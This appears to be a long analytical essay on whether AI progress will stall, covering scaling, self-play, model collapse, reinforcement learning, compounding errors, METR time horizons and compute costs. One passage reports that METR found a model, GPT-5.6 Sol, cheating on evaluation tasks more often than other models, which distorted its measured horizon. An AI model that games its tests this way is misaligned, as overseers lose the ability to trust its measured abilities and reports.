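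The press reports were therefore right that one expensive model had disappointed its makers, but they were a poor guide to what came next. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Since reasoning models appeared, the frontier on the index mentioned earlier has risen more than twice as fast as the scores of models without reasoning training.

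### Scoring the claim about size alone

By then Marcus was defending a narrower position. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argued that pure scaling, meaning more data and more chips, had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that this had been the subject of the 2022 essay. That is partly fair, because the essay did argue that deep learning would need help from other methods, particularly symbol manipulation. But the two paragraphs that Marcus reprinted in 2025 as the essay's core stop just before the sentence about a point of diminishing returns, the claim that GPT-4 contradicted.

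The narrow claim has held up well. Nobody has reached AGI only by enlarging a pre-trained model, and the leading companies stopped relying on that route. One of Marcus's examples was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, which used 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made basic mathematics and spelling mistakes. Models without reasoning training did keep improving, but some of the improvement came from better data and training methods rather than size.

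It is harder to say how much size contributes to the performance of reasoning models. Each starts from a pre-trained model, and we can't separate the effect of that model's size from the effect of the reasoning training using published scores for the finished models. In Snell and colleagues' tests, extra thinking helped little on the hardest questions, so a larger base model may be worth more once a developer also trains it to reason.

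Being right about size alone was also a poor basis for predicting a slowdown, because developers could change methods. Marcus did consider the main alternative, longer thinking. He expected it to help for a while on some kinds of problems, but thought it was probably not enough to rescue generative AI. The 2026 proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture went well beyond what most readers of that assessment would have expected in mathematics. Marcus had also observed that companies were demonstrating these systems almost entirely on mathematics and programming, where they could generate large amounts of verified training data, and he doubted that the method would work as well on open-ended real-world problems.

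## Learning from self-play and from a model's own output

Developers who run short of human text can have a system produce its own training material. A game program can play against copies of itself, which is called self-play, and a language model can train on solutions it wrote. According to the saturation argument, a system can learn only if information comes in from outside, and its own output provides none. If so, the system must stall near its starting level, or near human level if people trained it first.

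### What processing cannot add

The argument leans on a real theorem, the data processing inequality. Suppose X is a fact about the world, Y is some data about X, and Z is anything that a learner computes from Y without looking at X again. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. Software can make a blurred photograph of a number plate easier to read, but if a 3 and an 8 would have left the same blur, no software can tell which it was. A language model that has never seen last night's football score can write a million match reports without learning it.

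A game's rules, though, already determine perfect play, so by this measure anyone who knows the rules of chess has complete information about how to play it perfectly. The same is true of arithmetic. The number 2^67 − 1 determines its own factors, so finding them adds no information in this sense. Mathematicians knew from 1876 that the number was not prime, but nobody could name its factors until 1903, when Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The work reportedly took him three years of Sundays.

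The inequality limits what a learner can find out about facts it has no data on, but it doesn't stop the learner from working out the consequences of facts it already has. For a learner with limited computing power, those consequences can be most of what there is to learn.

### Information for a learner with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure this kind of learning. One of their puzzles is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from the rules of a board game and a training method and ended up as a large network that played better than any human. Classical information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training method are both short to write down.

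Their definition considers only programs that run within a time limit T. Among those, take the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

which is the length of the program in bits plus the average number of bits needed to record the data X with its help. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the learner. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either.

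By this measure, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. The string's ordinary entropy stays at k because the seed determines the whole string, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its entropy is close to n for any observer limited to a practical running time. Computation can also create structure. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and shapes called gliders emerge and travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but one with less does better by learning about gliders, which aren't part of the rules.

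We can learn much less from the theory about how far a learner can go. Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity, their measure of structure, can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data, given a standard assumption from cryptography. They describe this as a very modest amount, and warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee usefulness for any particular task. So the mathematics refutes the supposed proof that self-teaching must stall, but only experiments can show how far it can go.

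### From backgammon to Go

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that started with random weights and learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network estimated the chance of winning from each position. After each move, the training rule shifted the earlier estimate towards the later one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, the results came to influence the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening.

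Given only a plain description of the board, the network played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, which had learned from the moves of human experts. When Tesauro added hand-designed features, the network played much better than Neurogammon. Later versions trained for longer and searched further ahead.

| Version | Games of self-play | Result against leading human players |
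|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |

The matches were short and backgammon involves a lot of luck, so the exact order of these results means little. But TD-Gammon was clearly near the level of the best humans, and experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices. A sceptic could still argue that its strength came from the hand-designed features.

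Go was a cleaner test. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and knew only the rules. After three days of training, it beat the earlier program 100 games to 0, Axios reported in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). By then it had played about five million games against itself, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*.

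DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on games by human experts. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught one played better and was beating it within a day. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. In a match of 1,000 chess games against a 2016–17 version of Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

### How the search teaches the network

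Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, who built AlphaGo Zero, describe a loop in which the network makes the search stronger and the search supplies better moves for the network to learn from. For each position, the network produces a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The program explores about 1,600 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has hardly tried.
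2. The share of the exploration that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, usually better than the network's own.
3. The program picks its moves from these probabilities until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

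Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π·log p

where z is the result of the game, v the network's estimate of it, π the probabilities from the search and p the network's own probabilities.

For example, the network might give a certain move a probability of 5%. The search finds that the move captures a group of stones a few turns later, and 70% of the search ends up going to that move. Training then pushes the network's probability from 5% towards 70%. The next time a similar position arises, the network suggests the move immediately, and the search can look at what happens after the capture.

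The self-play loop stalls once search no longer finds better moves than the network does alone. AlphaGo Zero was still far from that point after a 40-day run. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Chess engines also kept finding better moves as they searched deeper, so a program that starts weak has a lot to learn from its own search.

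### Going round in circles

Self-play can also continue forever without improving the learner. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains to beat its latest version will switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the learner is no better than when it started. If it instead trains against the average of all its past versions, its average play approaches the unbeatable strategy of choosing each move a third of the time.

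Real games contain milder forms of such cycles. Self-play is easier in backgammon because the dice push players into varied positions. Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero's designers had to add random noise to its choices to make it try unusual moves. In the video game StarCraft II, one strategy often beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, so DeepMind trained its program AlphaStar against a league of past and specialised opponents.

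A program can also become very strong through self-play while keeping a serious weakness that its copies never exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to defeat KataGo, a leading Go program built on AlphaGo Zero's method. The opponent was otherwise a poor player, but it won more than 97% of its games with a trick that human experts could learn to use. KataGo did play very well against people, but self-play had left gaps that were found only by an opponent trained to look for them.

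### Models that train on their own text

Language models seemed to provide the best evidence for the saturation argument. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on a same-sized dataset generated by the previous one. The text got worse with each generation, a decline they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

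When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase appears once in the first training set, and each model on average reproduces the frequencies in its training data. The next set has a 37% chance of containing no copy of the phrase, and once the phrase is gone it can't come back. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is 84%. A phrase that starts with 100 copies will almost certainly last that long. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to this gradual loss of information about the real data.

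Shumailov and colleagues threw away most or all of the human text after the first generation, and the decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse no longer occurs if each generation trains on the real data plus all the synthetic data so far. They worked out the reason in a simple regression model. When new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates instead, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the training set and adds only about 1/i² as much squared error, so the total stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

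This reply answers the fear that AI-written text on the web will ruin future models. It doesn't show that a model can improve by training on its own text, since even in the regression model the error ends up higher than it began. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on the real data alone. The data processing inequality explains why the saturation argument is right for text that nobody has selected or checked.

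### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

During training, a reasoning model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks whether each attempt is right, and the training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and many people assumed it taught models to reason in new ways.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with pass@k, also called coverage, which is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points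 at 128 attempts.

An invented test with two problems shows how both results can be true at once.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 1% | 0.05% |
| Average pass@1 | 5.5% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 56% |

Training has made the model far more reliable on A, and has almost eliminated an approach that occasionally solved B.

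With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand for a set of school mathematics questions that the models rarely got right. The base model had answered 25 of them, and for 24 of those it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass the required tests by guessing. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

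They concluded that this training, as developers then practised it, makes models better at finding solutions already within their reach. That is good evidence for a weaker version of the saturation argument. But, as they acknowledge, what is "within reach" depends on the number of attempts, because with enough of them even random typing would produce a correct proof. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so in a sense its starting network could already play every brilliant game, and training only made some possible games more likely. A random player has about one chance in 3 × 10^25 of producing a particular sequence of ten opening moves.

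In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tested whether longer or better training can make very unlikely solutions likely. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and took precautions to keep its answers varied. On some tasks the trained model solved problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. The largest gains came where the original was weakest. On several mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the trained model could solve the same range of problems or a narrower one, much as in the earlier results.

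*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families. Its method uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The results show that training can raise the limit on what a model can solve. They don't contradict Yue and colleagues' finding about models that learn only from their own attempts, because these models had help from a teacher.

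### Tasks that a model sets itself

A fixed set of problems stops being useful as a model improves. Grading an attempt gives one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time, and none if the outcome is certain. Self-play in games avoids this automatically, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner and the result stays uncertain.

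*Absolute Zero* (2025) gives language models something similar. One model both proposes short programming tasks and solves them. The tasks come in three types:

- predict what a program will output for a given input
- find an input that produces a given output
- write a program that fits a set of examples.

Before accepting a task, the system runs the code to confirm that it works, is safe and gives the same result every time. The proposer gets no reward for tasks that the solver always or never gets right. For all other tasks, the reward is higher when the task is harder.

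After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters did better on average in mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more. A model with 14 billion parameters improved by about 13 points, compared with about 6 for one with 3 billion. The "zero" refers only to this stage, since the models had already been trained on a great deal of human text and code. These gains don't show how long the process can continue before the tasks become repetitive.

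### The proofs of October 2026

All of these language models were small. Much stronger ones have since provided evidence about the claim that a model trained on human text can't go beyond what people have written.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, from 2002, concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other. It states that even if some solution satisfies almost every constraint, finding one that satisfies more than a tiny fraction of them can be as hard as any problem in the class NP. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that for many optimisation problems this makes it infeasible to do even slightly better than the standard approximation methods.

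Lean accepted the proof. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper almost unreadable, but told him that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes used in earlier attempts. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three other computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone on the problem when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

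Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof holds in every dimension and settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle in all directions. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025.

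No training text could have contained these proofs, because nobody had written them. Human text may well have contained all the ingredients, as it did for the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. But if the limit of human text includes everything that follows from it, the saturation argument no longer predicts that a model will stall at any level people would notice.

Mathematicians have already learned from the model's results. The October 6 release included a proof that rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, within weeks people using publicly available models had produced a series of simpler versions, one of them three pages long.

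It is much harder to say what kind of training made this possible. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), linked from the October post, says training of the internal model began on August 28 and was still going on. Neither post describes the training method or data, or says how much of it the model generated itself. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 problems attempted, with the prompts public for only ten. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the system could be either a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no value outside mathematics.

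OpenAI has said a little more about some of its earlier systems. The team behind its mathematical olympiad model used general reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, without formal proof tools, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. During a set of research problems called First Proof, an OpenAI researcher watched a model solve two problems and then, as its training continued, at least three more. This suggests that reinforcement learning accounted for much of the improvement, but it doesn't establish that for the October model. The proofs refute the claim that human text sets the limit, but they don't show that self-generated data took the model past it.

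### Who marks the answers

The games and the experiments with language models suggest that a system can learn from its own output if something outside it separates good output from bad. In Go, the rules determine who won each game, and in programming tasks, running the code tests whether it works. Shumailov and colleagues' experiment had no such check, so errors passed from each generation to the next. The check only has to test a proposed answer, so it doesn't need to contain the answer already. Testing an answer is often far easier than finding one, as with multiplying Cole's two factors.

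The cycles in rock-paper-scissors show that a check is not enough by itself. A system can also only learn to satisfy the check it has. When Lean accepts a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that some readers of the Navier–Stokes solution worried that its Lean file covered a weaker claim than the written text.

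TechSpot notes that correctness is less clear-cut in creative work and ethical questions. In such areas a model can still learn from human judgements or from experiments, but the supply of those judgements and results limits how fast it can improve, however much text it generates.

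## Small errors, long tasks and the choice of measure

A proof is worthless if one step is wrong, and a longer proof has more steps that can go wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this into a general argument against language models at a debate at New York University in March 2023. His slide bore the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, choosing each in the light of the ones before. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

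(1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

The formula needs three premises:

- The error rate stays the same throughout the task.
- Each error is independent of the others.
- The model never repairs a mistake.

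A forecast about future models also depends on e staying close to its current value. LeCun's slide gave no value for e and no reason to expect it to stop falling.

### The same formula solved for length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, keep the three premises and ask how long a task a model can finish. If it gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete with probability s has about

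H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. They call H the horizon length.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the feasible task ten times longer. When errors are rare, the number of steps a model can complete with 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles this horizon. Repeated doublings look like a plateau on a chart of step accuracy, because horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps correspond to accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%.

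Doubling the horizon could still take a lot of compute. If the error per step fell with training compute as fast as the part of test loss above the floor, with the exponent of 0.18 used earlier, doubling the horizon would take 47 times the compute, or nearly two and a half years if compute grows fivefold a year. The error rate could also have a floor. If 0.1% of steps went wrong however good the model, no amount of compute would take the horizon past 693 steps. So the optimistic reading is right only if the error rate keeps falling towards zero, the pessimistic one is right only if it stops falling, and we can't tell from the formula which will happen.

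### Adding up a list of words

Sinha and colleagues also tested the premises. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, any failures should come only from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

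All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had the total right less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above half for 68 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink as models grew, though the researchers compared at most four sizes from any one family.

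Accuracy fell from turn to turn, which contradicts the premise of a constant error rate. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start because the conversation had grown long. It fell further as they inserted more errors. In models with over 200 billion parameters, length alone barely reduced accuracy, but errors in the record still did. The researchers suspect that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a pattern of errors.

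LeCun's premises were too generous to these models, because one error made the next more likely. But versions trained to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether all the earlier answers in the record were wrong or all were right. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the task right, or because their earlier reasoning no longer appeared in the record. Deleting old turns also helped models without reasoning, while telling them to check their work helped only partly.

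Reasoning made the largest difference when the models had to add many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six steps with 80% accuracy, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432. By the formula, those two figures correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that hardly any ordinary test could detect. However, the sums are a limited test of long work, because a model can add numbers in any order and there are many more ways to go wrong in real tasks.

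### Repairing mistakes

The premise about repair matters most for real work. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but later fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. Fixing 99 out of 100 lengthens the horizon another tenfold. Programmers make many mistakes and still finish large projects because compilers, tests and colleagues find most of them.

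Models can use the same aids. The system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture worked into a third day, and a proof checker tested the result. If errors are never repaired, LeCun's formula implies that such a run would almost certainly fail at any plausible error rate per token. The models still write one token at a time, so the forecast that only a major redesign could help looks wrong. A defender could reply that reasoning training and outside checkers amount to that redesign. In that case, the argument was sound for the models of early 2023 but of little use to someone planning for 2026.

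### Measuring the length of real tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured horizons on software work since March 2025. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It then has a model try each task, currently six times, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. When models complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the tasks are self-contained and that the people timed were new to them, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

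METR's first results showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The following March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months considered that prediction much too conservative.

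The error bars widened as the time horizons grew. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took eight hours or more. It had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. By May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

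METR (2026) began a standard evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. Sol broke the rules more often than any other public model METR had tested, according to R&D World.

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
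| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

The doubling time is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 would shift the whole trend by 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the original pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

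Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of a burst of fast growth on METR's chart could come from models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range.

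### A half-life for tasks

Toby Ord proposed a simple reading of METR's first results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it ties the horizons at different success rates to one another. For a model with a half-life of 12 hours:

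| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

The 99% horizon is 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon, so it lags by about six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, a model that can do a job 99% of the time arrives about three and a half years after one that can do it half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would make the lag about two years.

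Ord offered this as a rough fit and noted that people's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts, perhaps because people correct earlier mistakes. Later data fit a constant hazard less well. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. If the same hazard applied to every task, GPT-5 would get the same result six times running on fewer than one in ten. Much of the apparently random failure therefore comes from differences between tasks, some of which the model can do reliably and others not at all. Fithian's flat stretch also conflicts with a constant hazard per minute, under which the model should fail clearly more often on a half-hour task than on a two-minute one.

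If failures follow a pure half-life, a user who can recognise a good result can try again. Retrying does not help when the model cannot do a task at all, but the user can learn which tasks to avoid and get far better reliability on the rest than the table suggests.

### Straight lines that need exponential growth

Slowing gains in accuracy can appear as growth when progress is measured by the length of the tasks a system can complete. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examined five fields and found that performance in each rose roughly in a straight line as computing power multiplied, so steady growth concealed steeply diminishing returns.

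| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The evidence varies in quality. The protein result rests on five data points. The oil figures come from one company, and the researchers excluded three others for lack of good data. They also adjusted the figures to remove the trend of wells getting harder to find. Algorithms improved while computers got faster, so some of the gains that correlate with computing power may have come from software. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at about Kasparov's level.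 They defend the claim that computing power caused the gains by pointing to engineers' experiments and the large sums that organisations kept paying for bigger machines.

The general pattern still seems right, and it shows why people misjudge such fields. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took 19. The computing power that Go programs used nearly doubled every year, so it delivered large gains even though each unit added very little.

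Whether these gains count as slow depends on the scale. Elo points are logarithms of odds, so 242 more of them multiply a program's odds against a fixed opponent by four. Ten times the computing power therefore adds a constant to the rating but multiplies the odds. Weather forecasting can also be measured on a second scale, how far ahead forecasts stay accurate. The lines fitted by Thompson and colleagues imply that about 20 times the computing power makes a four-day forecast as accurate as a three-day forecast was before. A farmer waiting to harvest may care more about the extra day than about a gain of a third of a degree in accuracy.

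### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

The choice of measure can also make progress look like a sudden leap. Around 2022, researchers reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly at some size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo found that over 92% of these reports came from two ways of scoring. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first.

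When the answer to a sum has ten tokens, all ten must be right for the answer to count as exact. If accuracy per token rises with model size from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of exact answers rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Accuracy per token improves by the same amount each time, but a chart of exact answers stays nearly flat and then jumps. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact answers, the improvement was smooth. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

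The horizon formula applies here too, with length fixed and accuracy rising. A forecaster who tracked only exact answers would have seen scores stay near zero and might have predicted that larger models would never help. The smooth measure showed progress earlier. But the leap in exact answers is real for someone who needs the sum, because a total with one wrong digit is useless to them.

### What a planner should measure

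Changing the scale can make a rising curve bend upwards or downwards. If a score climbs from 1 to 2 to 3, its square root tapers and its exponential accelerates. A person who chooses the scale after seeing the data can therefore support either conclusion, and choosing task length because it shows growth is no better than choosing accuracy because it shows a taper. Sinha and colleagues give an independent reason for using task length, which is that employers pay people for their time. This is a fair argument for measuring tasks in hours, but it doesn't establish which success rate to require.

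The decision at hand can determine which success rate to use. An engineer who can easily test each result loses little when a model fails, so the 50% horizon is close to what matters. Someone who lets a model make payments without supervision needs something like the 99.9% horizon. A security team defending against an attacker who can try hundreds of times should worry about tasks the model completes only 1% of the time. For the same model, Ord's table gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a 99.9% horizon of one minute and a 1% horizon of 80 hours.

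Some facts are the same on any scale, such as which of two models does better on a given task and when a system first did a particular job. A true limit short of perfection also holds on any scale. For example, if accuracy per step can never pass 99%, the 50% horizon can never pass 69 steps. But if accuracy is approaching 100%, the flattening of its curve doesn't show where the horizon will stop. Forecasters can avoid most of the problems caused by the choice of scale by predicting the date when a system will do a specified job.

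The choice of tasks can matter even more than the scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their staff's use of AI. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's capability index into horizons and got 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. The companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing similar models narrowed the gap, but the converted horizons were still 33 and 41 times longer.

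METR would expect part of the gap, since its tasks are tidier than most jobs and its follow-up work found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result. Part may come from the conversion, which gives horizons well beyond 16 hours, the longest that METR trusts. Naam's critics also pointed out that people sometimes give a model an impossible task. This can greatly affect results at an 80% threshold, because if a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect system could not exceed 80%. Still, a manager deciding how much research to hand over should give the companies' figures more weight than a horizon extrapolated from a benchmark.

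METR has begun to measure a wider range of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon for "AI" would average over both kinds of work, so it would not describe either accurately.

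## Whether computing power and spending can keep growing

If each equal step forward takes ten times the computing power of the last, progress can continue only while someone can keep multiplying by ten. A sceptic can therefore accept every scaling curve and still predict a slowdown, because developers will run out of money, chips or electricity. The argument needs a growth rate for compute, a limit on what anyone would spend on one training run, and an assumption that efficiency stays roughly constant. A formula then gives the date:

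years left = log(B/C) / log(g/h)

Here C is the cost of the largest run today, B is the most anyone would pay, g is the yearly growth factor of compute, and h is the yearly growth factor of compute per dollar. The budget appears only inside a logarithm, so even a large mistake about it changes the date very little, and much less than a mistake about the growth rate would. For example, if costs grow tenfold a year, a budget ten times larger adds one year.

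### The 3.4-month doubling

Several forecasters took their growth rate from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute grew more than tenfold each year, mainly because researchers paid to use more chips in parallel. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident this would happen soon.

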